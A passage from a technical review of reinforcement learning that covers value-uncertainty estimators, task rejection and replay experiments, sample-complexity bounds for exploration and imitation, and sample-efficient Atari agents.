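Now consider a policy that takes an untried action b in the third state. The records contain the step from s₂ to s₃, so training moves u(s₂, a) to r_g + γu(s₃, b). No record shows what follows b, so u(s₃, b) keeps its random starting value. Substituting the definition of r_g gives

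$$u(s_2,a)-g(s_2,a)=\gamma\,\big[u(s_3,b)-g(s_3,b)\big]$$

If γ is 0.7, as in the paper's illustration, and u(s₃, b) is wrong by 1, the error is 0.7 at s₂ and 0.49 at s₁. More experience of the first two steps will not reduce it, because the missing data are from later steps. RND would assign almost no uncertainty to s₁ and s₂, since the agent has taken the first two steps before.

Zanger and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide networks,

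$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,(u-g)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[Q\big]$$

where the variance is taken over an infinite ensemble of separately trained value networks. The factor of one half appears because two random networks, u and g, contribute equally to the error. In practice the method uses one network with many output heads, and M heads match an ensemble of M + 1 networks.

The proof covers infinitely wide networks of a kind that doesn't learn new internal features, although learning them is most of what practical networks do. It also assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy, infinitely small training steps on all the data at once, and a condition that keeps bootstrapping from diverging. An agent that is still exploring constantly violates the first two assumptions.

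The theorem has another limitation, even if all its assumptions hold. It equates the error with the variance of an ensemble, not with the uncertainty a Bayesian would compute. The formula for that variance does not include the rewards, so under those assumptions, given the same states and actions, an ensemble would have the same spread whether the recorded rewards were nearly constant or erratic.

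### A test by refusal

Zanger and colleagues tested whether the estimates help with decisions by letting agents turn down tasks. In each 50-step episode, an agent moves around a small grid with coloured doors in its walls and earns 1 each time it opens a door of the requested colour. The agent learns from recorded data of a policy that was competent when the requested door was in the south or west wall but followed a fixed random network when it was in the north or east wall. Before each episode, the agent must reject four of six possible colours, and it then gets one of the other two. The data include most combinations of grid and colour, so familiarity alone is a poor guide to which tasks the agent can do.

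| How the agent chooses what to reject | Average return, grids up to size 5 | Average return, grids up to size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with the local error added | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3, randomized priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15, randomized priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35, randomized priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

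The new method did about as well as 35 networks, with much less computation. Unpatched RND did worse than rejecting at random, so a bad uncertainty estimate can do more harm than having none. The scores somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because they come from the best policy each reached during training, and the researchers tuned the settings on grids of size 10. The agents also received the grid as a list of 35 numbers, not as an image.

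### Dropout and evidential networks

Some estimators use a single network and no random target. One method, dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. The designer runs the same input through the network many times and uses the variance of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. This variance need not shrink as data accumulate, because the probability of switching off a unit stays the same however much the agent has learned.

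An evidential network returns a distribution over possible answers in one pass. In the common version for numerical predictions, it outputs a mean and three further numbers, α, β and ν, from which

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad u_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν works like a count of observations. If the noise has variance 1, then ν = 4 gives an epistemic variance of 0.25 and ν = 100 gives 0.01. But the network produces ν without actually counting observations, so the epistemic estimate is only as good as ν. Some versions compress the input with an encoder, then derive ν from how densely the training data cover the region around the compressed input.

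Bootstrapping can mislead an evidential network, as it misled the Bayesian regression on the hallway, because repeats of one wrong target look like evidence. Calibration doesn't remove the problem. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo et al., 2024) combines an evidential network with conformal inference, which adjusts prediction intervals to cover a chosen share of the observed outcomes, in this case 90%. But these outcomes are bootstrapped targets, so if the targets are wrong, an interval can cover 90% of them and still miss the true value.

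### Four requirements and what met them

In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues ran a common set of tests on estimators of these kinds, starting from four requirements that any good estimate should satisfy. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and it should be higher in environments very unlike the training one. The other two requirements concern agents that draw a random value estimate and take the action that looks best under that draw. Drawing from the epistemic distribution should lead to faster learning, and to better results when the environment changes, than drawing from the aleatoric distribution.

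They fitted a DQN with dropout, an ensemble, an evidential network, or deep kernel learning. Deep kernel learning passes the input through a neural network and then applies a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. They trained each combination five times on each of three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. To imitate an unfamiliar environment, they replaced the states with random noise. They also perturbed the states, actions, and transitions by varying amounts.

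| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty falls with training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling copes better with change | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Charpentier and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimated by the other three estimators rose during training or failed to settle. Deep kernel learning doesn't meet the two sampling requirements because it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

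The evidential network's complete success is weaker evidence than it seems, because pure noise is about the easiest unfamiliar input to recognize. Perturbed actions were the hardest case, and none of the four estimators had any guarantee there. An operator might worry about this case most. If a robot's brakes wear out, its camera images still look ordinary, so an estimator that measures how familiar the images are can't detect the problem.

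The poor result for ensembles is also dated, because the tested ensemble had no randomized priors, whereas the ensembles that did well at rejecting tasks in 2025 had them. The two experiments also tested different abilities. To spot noise, an agent must be sensitive to strange inputs, while to reject tasks it must be sensitive to gaps in its knowledge further along the path. The collapse between clusters in 2026 suggests that the doubts about plain ensembles were justified. No estimator did best on all these tests, and the studies share too few tasks for their rankings to be combined.

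### Choosing what to learn from

An agent can also use its uncertainty to choose which past transitions to train on. Most deep agents store these transitions in a replay buffer and draw training examples from it. Prioritized replay favours transitions with a large gap between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate. But a transition with a random reward keeps producing large gaps even after the agent has learned the reward's mean perfectly. Exploration researchers call a similar failure the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that seeks out surprises and ends up watching static.

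Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead set the priority to

$$p=\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{u_{\text{epistemic}}}{u_{\text{aleatoric}}}\Big)$$

which is the information that one noisy observation gives about an unknown mean. If the epistemic variance is 1, a transition with noise variance 1 gets a priority of 0.35 and one with noise variance 9 gets 0.05.

Their epistemic term includes the ensemble's disagreement and also the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the target, because networks can agree and still be wrong.

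Across 57 Atari games, this priority gave a higher median score than the older methods throughout training. One comparison was with an identical ensemble that used the old priority, so the ensemble alone doesn't explain the gain. The results average three runs per game, and the new priority did worse on some games, including *Breakout* and *Krull*.

Uncertainty about a training target calls for the opposite treatment. Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, gave less weight to targets with high estimated variance and reported significantly better sample efficiency. The two ideas are compatible because an agent has more to learn where its own estimate is poor, but should rely less on a target that is itself uncertain.

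A simpler scheme has mixed results. In *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026) store a transition twice if its evidential uncertainty exceeds a falling threshold and its reward is positive. Over ten trials on a simplified *Space Invaders*, the better of their two settings scored 258, compared with 222 for the agent they built on, by Stutts and colleagues. On *Freeway*, both settings scored about 51, while an older ensemble method scored 57.

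In their results on MountainCar, a task about driving an underpowered car up a hill, the new agent averaged −188 and −190 with its two settings, while the old one averaged −172. In the standard version of the task, the agent loses one point at every step, so the rule should never store anything twice and the new agent should behave like the old one. Unless something else differed between the agents, gaps of this size in such tables can come from chance alone.

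### Judging an estimate without the right answer

Nobody can compute the true value uncertainty for a deep network, so studies judge its uncertainty estimates indirectly. Researchers can compare estimates with the true uncertainty when the process is small enough to solve by hand.

The most common test of an agent's uncertainty estimates is whether they help it explore. If an agent that uses them to explore finds rewards sooner, the estimates were presumably informative. However, distorted estimates may guide exploration best. Diaz-Bone and colleagues first built an estimator that preserves the full distribution over value functions, in which positive and negative leftovers from different steps can cancel. They then replaced each leftover with its absolute size so that none could cancel, and the agent explored better. An operator who wants to know how far off a value estimate might be would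 still have reason to prefer the first estimator.

An agent can also explore badly for reasons unrelated to its uncertainty estimate. In a U-shaped maze, Diaz-Bone and colleagues' agent stalled because more and more neurons in its networks became inactive and the networks could no longer adapt to the changing objective. Periodically mixing new random weights into the networks let the agent continue.

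A more direct test is whether an estimator can detect unfamiliar states. Researchers collect familiar and unfamiliar states and calculate how often a random unfamiliar state gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a random familiar one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The test measures how well an estimator detects novelty, which is not the same as uncertainty about value. In the chain example, s₁ is thoroughly familiar, but its value is still unknown. Conversely, a robot may correctly predict where a corridor with green walls leads even if it has never seen one.

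The most direct test of an uncertainty estimate is whether it correlates with measured error. The researcher runs the policy many times from each test state, averages the returns to estimate the true value, and checks whether the network's error is larger where its uncertainty is larger. This requires a simulator or a great many real episodes, and it works only for states where an episode can be started. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate wouldn't correlate perfectly with error, because a poorly informed prediction is sometimes right by chance.

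Neither detection nor correlation depends on the scale of the uncertainties. If an agent reports uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 where its errors are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect even though every uncertainty is ten times too small. Task rejection has the same weakness, since the agent only needs to rank six colours. A ranking is enough to choose which corridor to explore next or which memory to replay, but an operator who wants the robot to stop whenever its value estimate could be off by more than 10 needs uncertainties of the right size.

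## How many samples does learning to act need, compared with learning to predict?

An agent might face a lock that opens after 20 correct button presses, with two buttons to choose from at each step. The correct button advances the lock one step, and the wrong button jams it for the rest of the episode. The agent can see which step it has reached. It earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens and nothing otherwise.

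If the agent presses buttons at random, it opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰ in each episode, so it needs about a million episodes on average to get its first reward. Until then every reward is zero, so the agent can't learn anything from the rewards.

An agent that records what it has tried does far better. With 20 steps and two buttons, there are only 40 state-action pairs. If the agent steers every episode towards a pair it hasn't tried, it tests at least one new pair each time, so it needs at most 40 episodes. The limit is actually 21, because every failed episode ends with a wrong button that the agent won't press again at that step, and there is only one wrong button at each of the 20 steps.

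A learner that sees one successful demonstration needs no trials, because the demonstration shows the correct button for each of the 20 steps. The task becomes a prediction problem with 20 labelled examples. An agent without a demonstration has to find those labels itself, and the number of trials this takes depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

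Treating every untried state-action pair as if it might give the maximum reward is a simple form of optimism. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) uses a more refined version. For each pair, the agent keeps an interval of plausible values for every transition probability. It then finds the policy with the highest return in the most favourable decision process that fits those intervals. It follows this policy until it has collected enough new data on some pair, narrows that pair's intervals, and plans again.

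Optimism works because acting on an overestimate gives the agent data to correct it. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, the optimistic estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. If the policy the agent chose performs as well as expected, it is therefore close to the best. If it performs worse, the agent has collected data on the state-action pairs it overrated. It can't overrate the same pair forever, because each visit narrows the intervals.

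In posterior sampling, the agent draws a decision process at random from its posterior before each episode, rather than choosing the most favourable one. It then computes the best policy for that process and follows it until the episode ends. If the agent knows that it faces a lock but doesn't know the combination, it draws a combination that fits everything it has seen, presses the buttons it is sure of, and then guesses. Each failure rules out a wrong button, so this agent also needs at most 21 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN, which acts on one randomly chosen network from its ensemble, approximates posterior sampling for problems that are too large for an exact posterior.

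Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, argue that adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward gives the estimate too much influence when the agent has little data. Their agent plans with a weighted average instead:

$$\tilde r=(1-p)\,\hat r+p\,u,\qquad p=\frac{u}{u_{\max}}$$

Here r̂ is the estimated reward for a state and action, u is the epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and u_max is the largest possible value of u. For example, suppose that u_max is 1 and two actions have estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. If u is 0.9 for both, adding u as a simple bonus gives 1.7 and 1.1, while the weighted average gives 0.89 and 0.83, so the unreliable estimates give the agent little reason to prefer the first action. Once u falls to 0.1, the averages are 0.73 and 0.19, and the agent follows its estimates.

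Ma and Lee proved that, when the required accuracy is high, their method comes within logarithmic factors of the fewest samples any algorithm could guarantee. Their experiments used small tasks, with tables instead of neural networks. On Chain, a standard task with five states, the new agent averaged 3,473 points over 1,000 steps and posterior sampling averaged 3,158. Two older methods with simple bonuses scored 3,462 and 3,465. With a standard error of 16, their scores are too close to the new agent's to show which method is better. The differences were larger on DeepSea, a grid where, as with the lock, only a long, exact sequence of moves earns the main reward. Posterior sampling scaled poorly as the grid grew.

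The method can also provably fail. Ma and Lee constructed a two-action problem in which the agent's prior is confident but wrong. The agent starts with so little uncertainty that, with high probability, it keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely.

### Learning with a table

An agent that keeps a table can't generalize from one state to another. Dann and Brunskill counted the episodes in which such an agent follows a policy whose expected return is more than ε below the best. With S states, A actions and horizon H, they proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

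$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

and that their own algorithm needs at most about S times as many. Both statements leave out constants and logarithms.

Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The largest possible return is 10, and we allow an error of 1, a tenth of that. The lower bound is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 episodes, and the upper bound is 4 million.

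A supervised learner would also need about 40,000 samples to estimate the biases of 400 unrelated coins, one for each entry in the table, because estimating each bias to within about a tenth takes on the order of 100 tosses. So when nothing generalizes across entries, learning to act takes roughly as many samples as learning to predict. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) point out in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that the best known bounds for tables are nearly the same whether the agent has to travel to each state or can start from any state.

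The constants matter a great deal if you want a guarantee. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm includes a number m, which sets how many episodes' worth of visits to a pair count as enough data. In the example above, allowing a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives m ≈ 190 billion. At one episode per second, that many episodes would take about 6,000 years. The algorithm would probably learn much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

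### Why the horizon drops out

The horizon cancels in the 40,000-episode example if the allowed error is always a tenth of the largest return, because then ε = H/10 and H²/ε² is 100 for every horizon. It also cancels if you rescale the rewards so that the largest return is 1.

The bound contains H² and not a higher power because the variance of the next state's value can't be large at every step. These local variances obey a Bellman equation, like the epistemic variances discussed earlier, and their expected sum along the path is the variance of the return. The return lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't exceed H²/4. Bounding each step separately would give H³. The next state's value can be anywhere between 0 and about H, so its variance at any single step can be of order H².

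Rescaling rewards to at most 1/H per step, however, assumes that no single step matters much, whereas in the lock one step gives all the reward. Jiang and Agarwal suggested in 2018 that a fair comparison between long and short tasks should limit only the total reward. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow as a power of H, even with a fixed number of states and actions. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted this in 2020 with an algorithm for which the number grows only as a power of log H.

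Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the logarithm as well. Their algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{(SA)^{O(S)}\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^5}$$

episodes, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. H doesn't appear at all. With the same number of episodes, they can also estimate the value of every policy to within ε, including policies that the agent never ran.

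The trade-off is that the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For 100 states and 4 actions, 400¹⁰⁰ is about 10²⁶⁰. The result answers a theoretical question and was not meant as a practical algorithm. Li and colleagues describe a bound from earlier work that is better for practical purposes. It keeps a power of log H but otherwise grows as SA/ε² + S²A/ε. In the same example, with ε at a tenth of the largest return, this is 40,000 + 400,000 = 440,000, before constants and logarithms.

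"Horizon-free" refers to the number of episodes. A longer episode contains more decisions, so total experience still grows with H. The result also requires the transition probabilities to be the same at every step, so that a long episode provides many observations of the same few states. This doesn't help with the lock, because making it longer adds new states, or with a process unrolled into a separate copy of each state for each time step.

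### When there are too many states to list

A robot that learns from camera images has to generalize. Supervised learning generalizes well if it has good features, which are numbers computed from the input that make the answer easy to express. If the answer is a weighted sum of d features, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of d, however many possible inputs there are. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the same doesn't hold for learning to act.

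Their proof replaces the lock with a tree. The agent again makes 20 choices between two actions, but every sequence of choices leads to a different state. There are about a million end states, and one of them gives a reward of 1. Recording which state-action pairs are untried no longer helps much, because the tree has about two million pairs and the agent has to search the end states one by one.

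The difficult part of the proof is giving this tree good features. Du and colleagues assigned each state a list of d numbers, chosen so that the lists for any two states are nearly perpendicular, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives almost 0. Multiplying a list by itself in the same way gives about 1. At each level of the tree, the state on the path to the prize has an optimal value of 1 and the others have 0. Using that state's list as the weights gives a weighted sum of about 1 for that state and about 0 for the others, so a linear function fits the optimal values closely.

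The features are the same wherever the reward is, so they guarantee that suitable weights exist but don't help find them. With an allowed fitting error of 0.1, about 22,000 features, which can be chosen at random, are enough to make the lower bound reach a million episodes, up to a constant factor.

The lower bound holds even if the agent knows the whole tree in advance and lacks only the rewards. Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from a distribution mismatch, because the agent doesn't know where its predictions need to be accurate until it knows which states a good policy visits. The bound isn't due to a failure of supervised learning, which would need few samples if given a fixed distribution of states to learn on.

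Fitting the values exactly avoids this difficulty if transitions and rewards are deterministic. The agent starts with all weight vectors that could be correct. Each episode that contradicts its prediction adds a linear equation that removes one dimension from this set, so with d features, its predictions can be wrong in at most d episodes. This argument fails when transitions or rewards are random, because a single surprising outcome might be due to chance.

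In 2020 Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that an agent can still need exponentially many samples when values are exactly linear, if the number of actions is also exponential. In their construction, the best action was only minutely better than the others. Wang and colleagues showed that a clear gap between the best action and the second-best would not help an agent that can learn only by running episodes from the start.

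Consider a process in which one secret action is the best in almost every state. Any other action either moves the agent to the state named after that action or ends the useful part of the episode. The chance of continuing is at most one half at each step, so the chance of continuing for 20 steps is at most about one in a million. Before the last step, the rewards and transitions contain no information about the secret action unless the agent happens to take it. The agent therefore has to guess one action out of exponentially many, or reach the last step by luck.

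This problem is easy in a simulator that can start from any state. The designer can place the agent at the last step, where the rewards are a linear function of the features, and find the weights by ordinary regression. The same robot could therefore need exponentially more experience in a real building than in such a simulator.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that an exponential lower bound on samples holds even if the number of actions grows only as a small power of the number of features or the horizon, rather than exponentially. It holds even with a simulator (though without a guaranteed gap). For a fixed number of actions, they found algorithms that need only polynomially many samples in several of these settings, but the exponent grows with the number of actions.

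| What the features can express | Other conditions | Growth in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy, with a small error | Deterministic process, known transitions | Exponential |
| The best policy, exactly | Deterministic process, known transitions | Exponential |
| Optimal action values, exactly | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Polynomial |
| Optimal action values, exactly, with a clear gap | Exponentially many actions, episodes from the start only | Exponential |
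| Optimal action values, exactly, with a clear gap | Simulator that can start from any state | Polynomial |
| Optimal state and action values, on reachable states only | Number of actions grows with features and horizon | Exponential |
| Optimal state and action values, on all states | Features of all states known in advance | Polynomial |

The last two rows are worded almost identically, but their sample requirements differ exponentially. Weisz and colleagues explain that features which also fit the values of unreachable states contain information about which states are reachable. In robotics, the set of reachable positions often has a complicated shape, so a designer is unlikely to have such features.

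Other assumptions that make a polynomial number of samples enough again restrict how the process behaves, not just its optimal values. One is that the transition probabilities are linear in the features. Another, called completeness, is that applying the Bellman update to any linear value function gives another linear function, so each step of bootstrapping is a regression problem whose target a linear function can fit. These assumptions are much stronger than requiring only that the model can represent a good answer, and designers can rarely check them for a neural network.

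Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a single measure that covers all these cases, called the decision-estimation coefficient. Let M̄ be the agent's current guess about the environment. The coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^{M}(\pi_M)-f^{M}(\pi)-c\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The agent picks a probability distribution p over policies, and an adversary then picks the true environment M. The first two terms give the regret, which is the return of the best policy in M minus the return of the policy π that the agent runs. D² measures how easily the data from one episode would reveal that M̄ is wrong, and c sets the weight given to that information. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always find policies that either perform well or produce informative data. In the tree,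 suppose the guess M̄ has no prize. For any p, the adversary can put the prize at an end state that the agent reaches with probability at most one in a million. The regret is then almost 1 and the episode reveals almost nothing, so the coefficient stays near 1 unless c is enormous. Foster and colleagues proved that the coefficient sets a lower limit on the regret of any algorithm. They also gave a general algorithm that comes close to this limit whenever the environment is easy enough to estimate.

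### When exploration takes more computation than prediction

An agent might have enough samples to find a good policy and still be unable to compute it in a reasonable time. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) compares the computation needed for learning to act and learning to predict. It studies environments with a few hidden states, each of which produces many different observations. For example, a building might have ten rooms and millions of possible camera images. Each image could come from only one room, but the agent doesn't know how to tell which one.

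In such environments, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of rooms and with the logarithm of the number of possible decoding rules, for both prediction and reinforcement learning. The obstacle can instead be the time needed to process those samples. Golowich and colleagues built a family of environments in which exploring takes far longer than solving the matching prediction problem, where exploring means finding a set of policies that together reach every hidden state with a reasonable probability.

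Their proof relies on a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example consists of a random string and a label for whether the bits at those positions add up to an odd or an even number, but the label is wrong almost half the time. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard. Golowich and colleagues assume that as the gap δ between the error rate and one half shrinks toward zero, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

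A simplified version of their environment has two hidden states, 0 and 1. Each observation contains a random string and a noisy parity note with the hidden state added. A predictor receives a label correlated with the hidden state. It adds the label to the note, which cancels the hidden state and leaves an ordinary noisy parity example. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only cancel the hidden state by combining two observations from the same episode, which also combines the noise of both notes.

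Suppose each note is correct 51% of the time and the predictor's labels are correct 75% of the time. The predictor then gets parity examples that are correct 50.5% of the time, while the agent's are correct only 50.02% of the time. Under the cryptographic assumption, such a difference can make the agent's problem harder by any chosen power of the problem size.

Golowich and colleagues also considered an agent that earns rewards and can use a tool that solves prediction problems perfectly. They designed environments in which every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states. Because these distributions don't differ, the agent can't construct a useful prediction problem for the tool. If certain encryption methods are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn a good policy in these environments, even with the tool.

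Both results depend on unproven assumptions of a kind that cryptographers widely accept. The result about exploration compares it only with prediction problems whose data could have come from a policy in one of the same environments, and Golowich and colleagues could not remove this restriction. They also show that learning to act reduces to prediction in several common cases: when the horizon is one, when the hidden states change deterministically, and when a fixed dataset already covers everything any policy might reach. They acknowledge a considerable gap between these easy cases and the environments in their proofs.

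### Copying an expert

An agent with demonstrations doesn't need to search, because an expert's path through the tree leads straight to the prize. Du and colleagues conclude more generally that if a linear function of the features can express the expert's policy, imitation needs only polynomially many samples, while reinforcement learning without demonstrations can need exponentially many.

But small errors in imitation can compound over long horizons. Suppose a learner that has copied the lock's combination has a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button at each step. It would open the 20-step lock in 82% of episodes, but a 200-step lock in only 13%.

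If every step gives a reward of 1 and a mistake loses all later rewards, the total loss grows roughly with the square of the episode length. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the learner loses about 5 points out of 100 in a 100-step episode and about 19 out of 200 in a 200-step episode. A longer episode has more chances for a mistake, and each mistake can affect more steps. If the learner can recover after losing three steps of reward, however, the loss is only about 0.3 points in the shorter episode and 0.6 in the longer one.

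So whether errors compound depends partly on whether the learner can recover from them, and an expert's demonstrations seldom show recovery. One remedy is to let the learner act while the expert labels the situations it gets into. This gives the learner data on its own mistakes, but someone has to supervise it while it is still making them.

Errors need not compound if the learner can match the expert exactly. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and its policy is one of a million candidates. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with the expert throughout n demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than a fraction q of episodes has a probability of at most (1 − q)ⁿ of passing this test. Multiplying this bound by a million accounts for all the candidates and shows that 185 demonstrations are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen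 policy follows the expert from start to finish in at least 90% of episodes. This number doesn't depend on the length of the episodes, because each demonstration counts as one example.

This argument doesn't remove the dependence on the horizon in every case. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the horizon, so the number of demonstrations needed also grows with the horizon. The argument also fails for continuous actions such as steering angles, because a learned steering angle will never equal the expert's exactly. The effect of these small errors depends on the physical system. Suppose a robot starts 1 millimetre off course. If each step increases the deviation by 10%, the robot is about 117 millimetres off course after 50 steps. If each step shrinks the deviation by 10%, the robot stays within 10 millimetres of its course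 even if it adds a new error of 1 millimetre at every step.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

An exponential lower bound shows that some problems in a class are very hard, but not whether a particular robot's task is one of them. The tree is hard because the agent gets no hint until it finds the prize, but many real tasks reward partial progress. If the lock gave a small reward for each correct button, an agent that just repeated whatever had been rewarded before would open it after about 21 episodes on average, without estimating its uncertainty.

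Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not unusual, since almost any set of features makes the tree hard. This is a good reason not to rely on features alone, but it doesn't show that rewards in real tasks are as uninformative as a reward at only one of a million end states.

Worst-case theory is a poor guide even to prediction. Golowich and colleagues note that researchers believe many of the functions neural networks can represent are computationally intractable to learn in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train such networks to predict accurately. Natural data evidently have some helpful structure that the theory doesn't describe. Agents' environments may have similar structure, so Golowich and colleagues compared the difficulty of exploration with that of prediction instead of asking whether exploration is hard in absolute terms.

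An exponential lower bound can be small at realistic problem sizes. The lower bound of Weisz and colleagues is 2 raised to a constant times the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, both terms equal 10, so if the constant were 1, the bound would be only 1,024 simulator queries, which is no obstacle. Such a bound becomes prohibitive only for much larger problems.

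Dann and Brunskill's upper bound limits how many episodes the agent spends on poor policies, but not when those episodes occur or how badly they go. An optimistic agent can perform well for a long time and then try an untested action because that action now has the highest estimate. Even when the bound is low, an operator therefore can't take a run of good episodes as proof that the poor ones are over.

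## How much experience do current systems need?

Researchers measure how long a particular agent takes to learn a particular task, because engineers can't work this out from worst-case bounds. The results depend heavily on what the agent starts with. Some agents start with random weights and learn everything from their own trials, while others start with human demonstrations or a network already trained on large amounts of text.

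### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a common test for agents that start from nothing. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes the rules: there are 26 video games, and the agent may make 100,000 decisions in each. Every decision lasts four frames, so this amounts to about two hours of play. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) gives the standard score for a game:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A-R}{H-R}$$

Here A is the agent's points, R is a random policy's, and H is the human average. Random play therefore scores 0 and average human play scores 1.

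An average over games can hide large differences. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 148.9 points on *Breakout* for its agent of the same name. Random play gets 1.7 points and people average 30.5, so on a scale where random play is 0 and the human average is 1, the agent scores 5.1. On *Alien* it scores 0.07. The mean of the two is 2.6, well above the human average, even though the agent is far below it on *Alien*. Researchers therefore also report the median and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

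The original DQN reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on these games, but it trained on 200 million frames of each, 500 times the allowance. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent whose mean and median scores both beat the human level after two hours of play. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") followed in 2023, with a higher mean than EfficientZero but a lower median. The highest scores in the table below come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024). The figures for BBF and for DreamerV3, another 2023 agent, come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), in which Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested a new agent of their own.

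| Agent | Use of a learned model of the game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | None | 2.20 | 0.959 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Planning | 1.904 | 1.160 |
| BBF (2023) | None | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practice | 1.120 | 0.466 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Planning | 2.428 | 1.286 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Practice | 1.566 | 0.713 |
| Simulus (2025) | Practice | 1.645 | 0.982 |
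| Stabilized deep Q-learning (2026) | None | 1.799 | 1.045 |

The largest improvement came in 2021. Since then the best median in the table has risen only from 1.160 to 1.286, and the agents from 2025 and 2026 don't match EfficientZero V2. Cohen and colleagues left planning agents out of their comparison because planning can be added to any learned model and typically takes much more computation. Chen and colleagues' comparison also omits both versions of EfficientZero. Their agent has the best median of those they list, but EfficientZero had a higher median five years earlier.

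Small score differences between papers mean little, because scores for the same algorithm can vary widely from one paper to another. For DreamerV3, Cohen and colleagues list 12,250 points on *BattleZone* and 31 on *Breakout*, while *NASDAQ* (2026) lists 20,300 and 10. Training settings also affect scores. BBF's interquartile mean is 1.045 in Chen and colleagues' table, but only 0.84 in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). To save computation, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox trained BBF a quarter as much per game step in that paper as its designers did at their best setting.

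### What produced the gains

In many games the score rarely changes, but an agent can still learn at every step by trying to predict what it will see next, because the screen changes all the time. This is the main advantage of a learned dynamics model, often called a world model.

Simulus repeats four steps. It plays the real game and stores what happens. It trains an encoder that compresses each image into a short sequence of tokens. It trains a model to predict the next tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends. Finally, it trains its policy only on episodes that this model generates, which takes computation but no game time. EfficientZero instead uses its model to search through possible continuations before it moves.

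A learned model can also help on real robots. *WorldSample* (2026) reports that generated experience cut the average number of training steps from 56,000 to 23,000, although the reduction in physical interaction was smaller. The model's accuracy limits the benefit, because a policy trained in an inaccurate model learns the model's errors.

Agents also learn more from each real step by training on it repeatedly. DQN makes one training update for every four steps in the game. BBF works best with eight updates per step, 32 times as many, which comes to 800,000 updates in two hours of play. Although BBF has no world model to practise in, it also gets a training signal from every frame by learning to predict its own compressed representation of future states.

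Reuse stops helping at some point. Chen and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight updates per step on four games. Performance peaked at a moderate amount of reuse on *Alien* and *Amidar* and at a low amount on *Breakout*, but kept improving with more reuse on *BankHeist*. With more reuse, a few of the network's weights grew much larger than the rest, which they link to the network losing its ability to learn new things.

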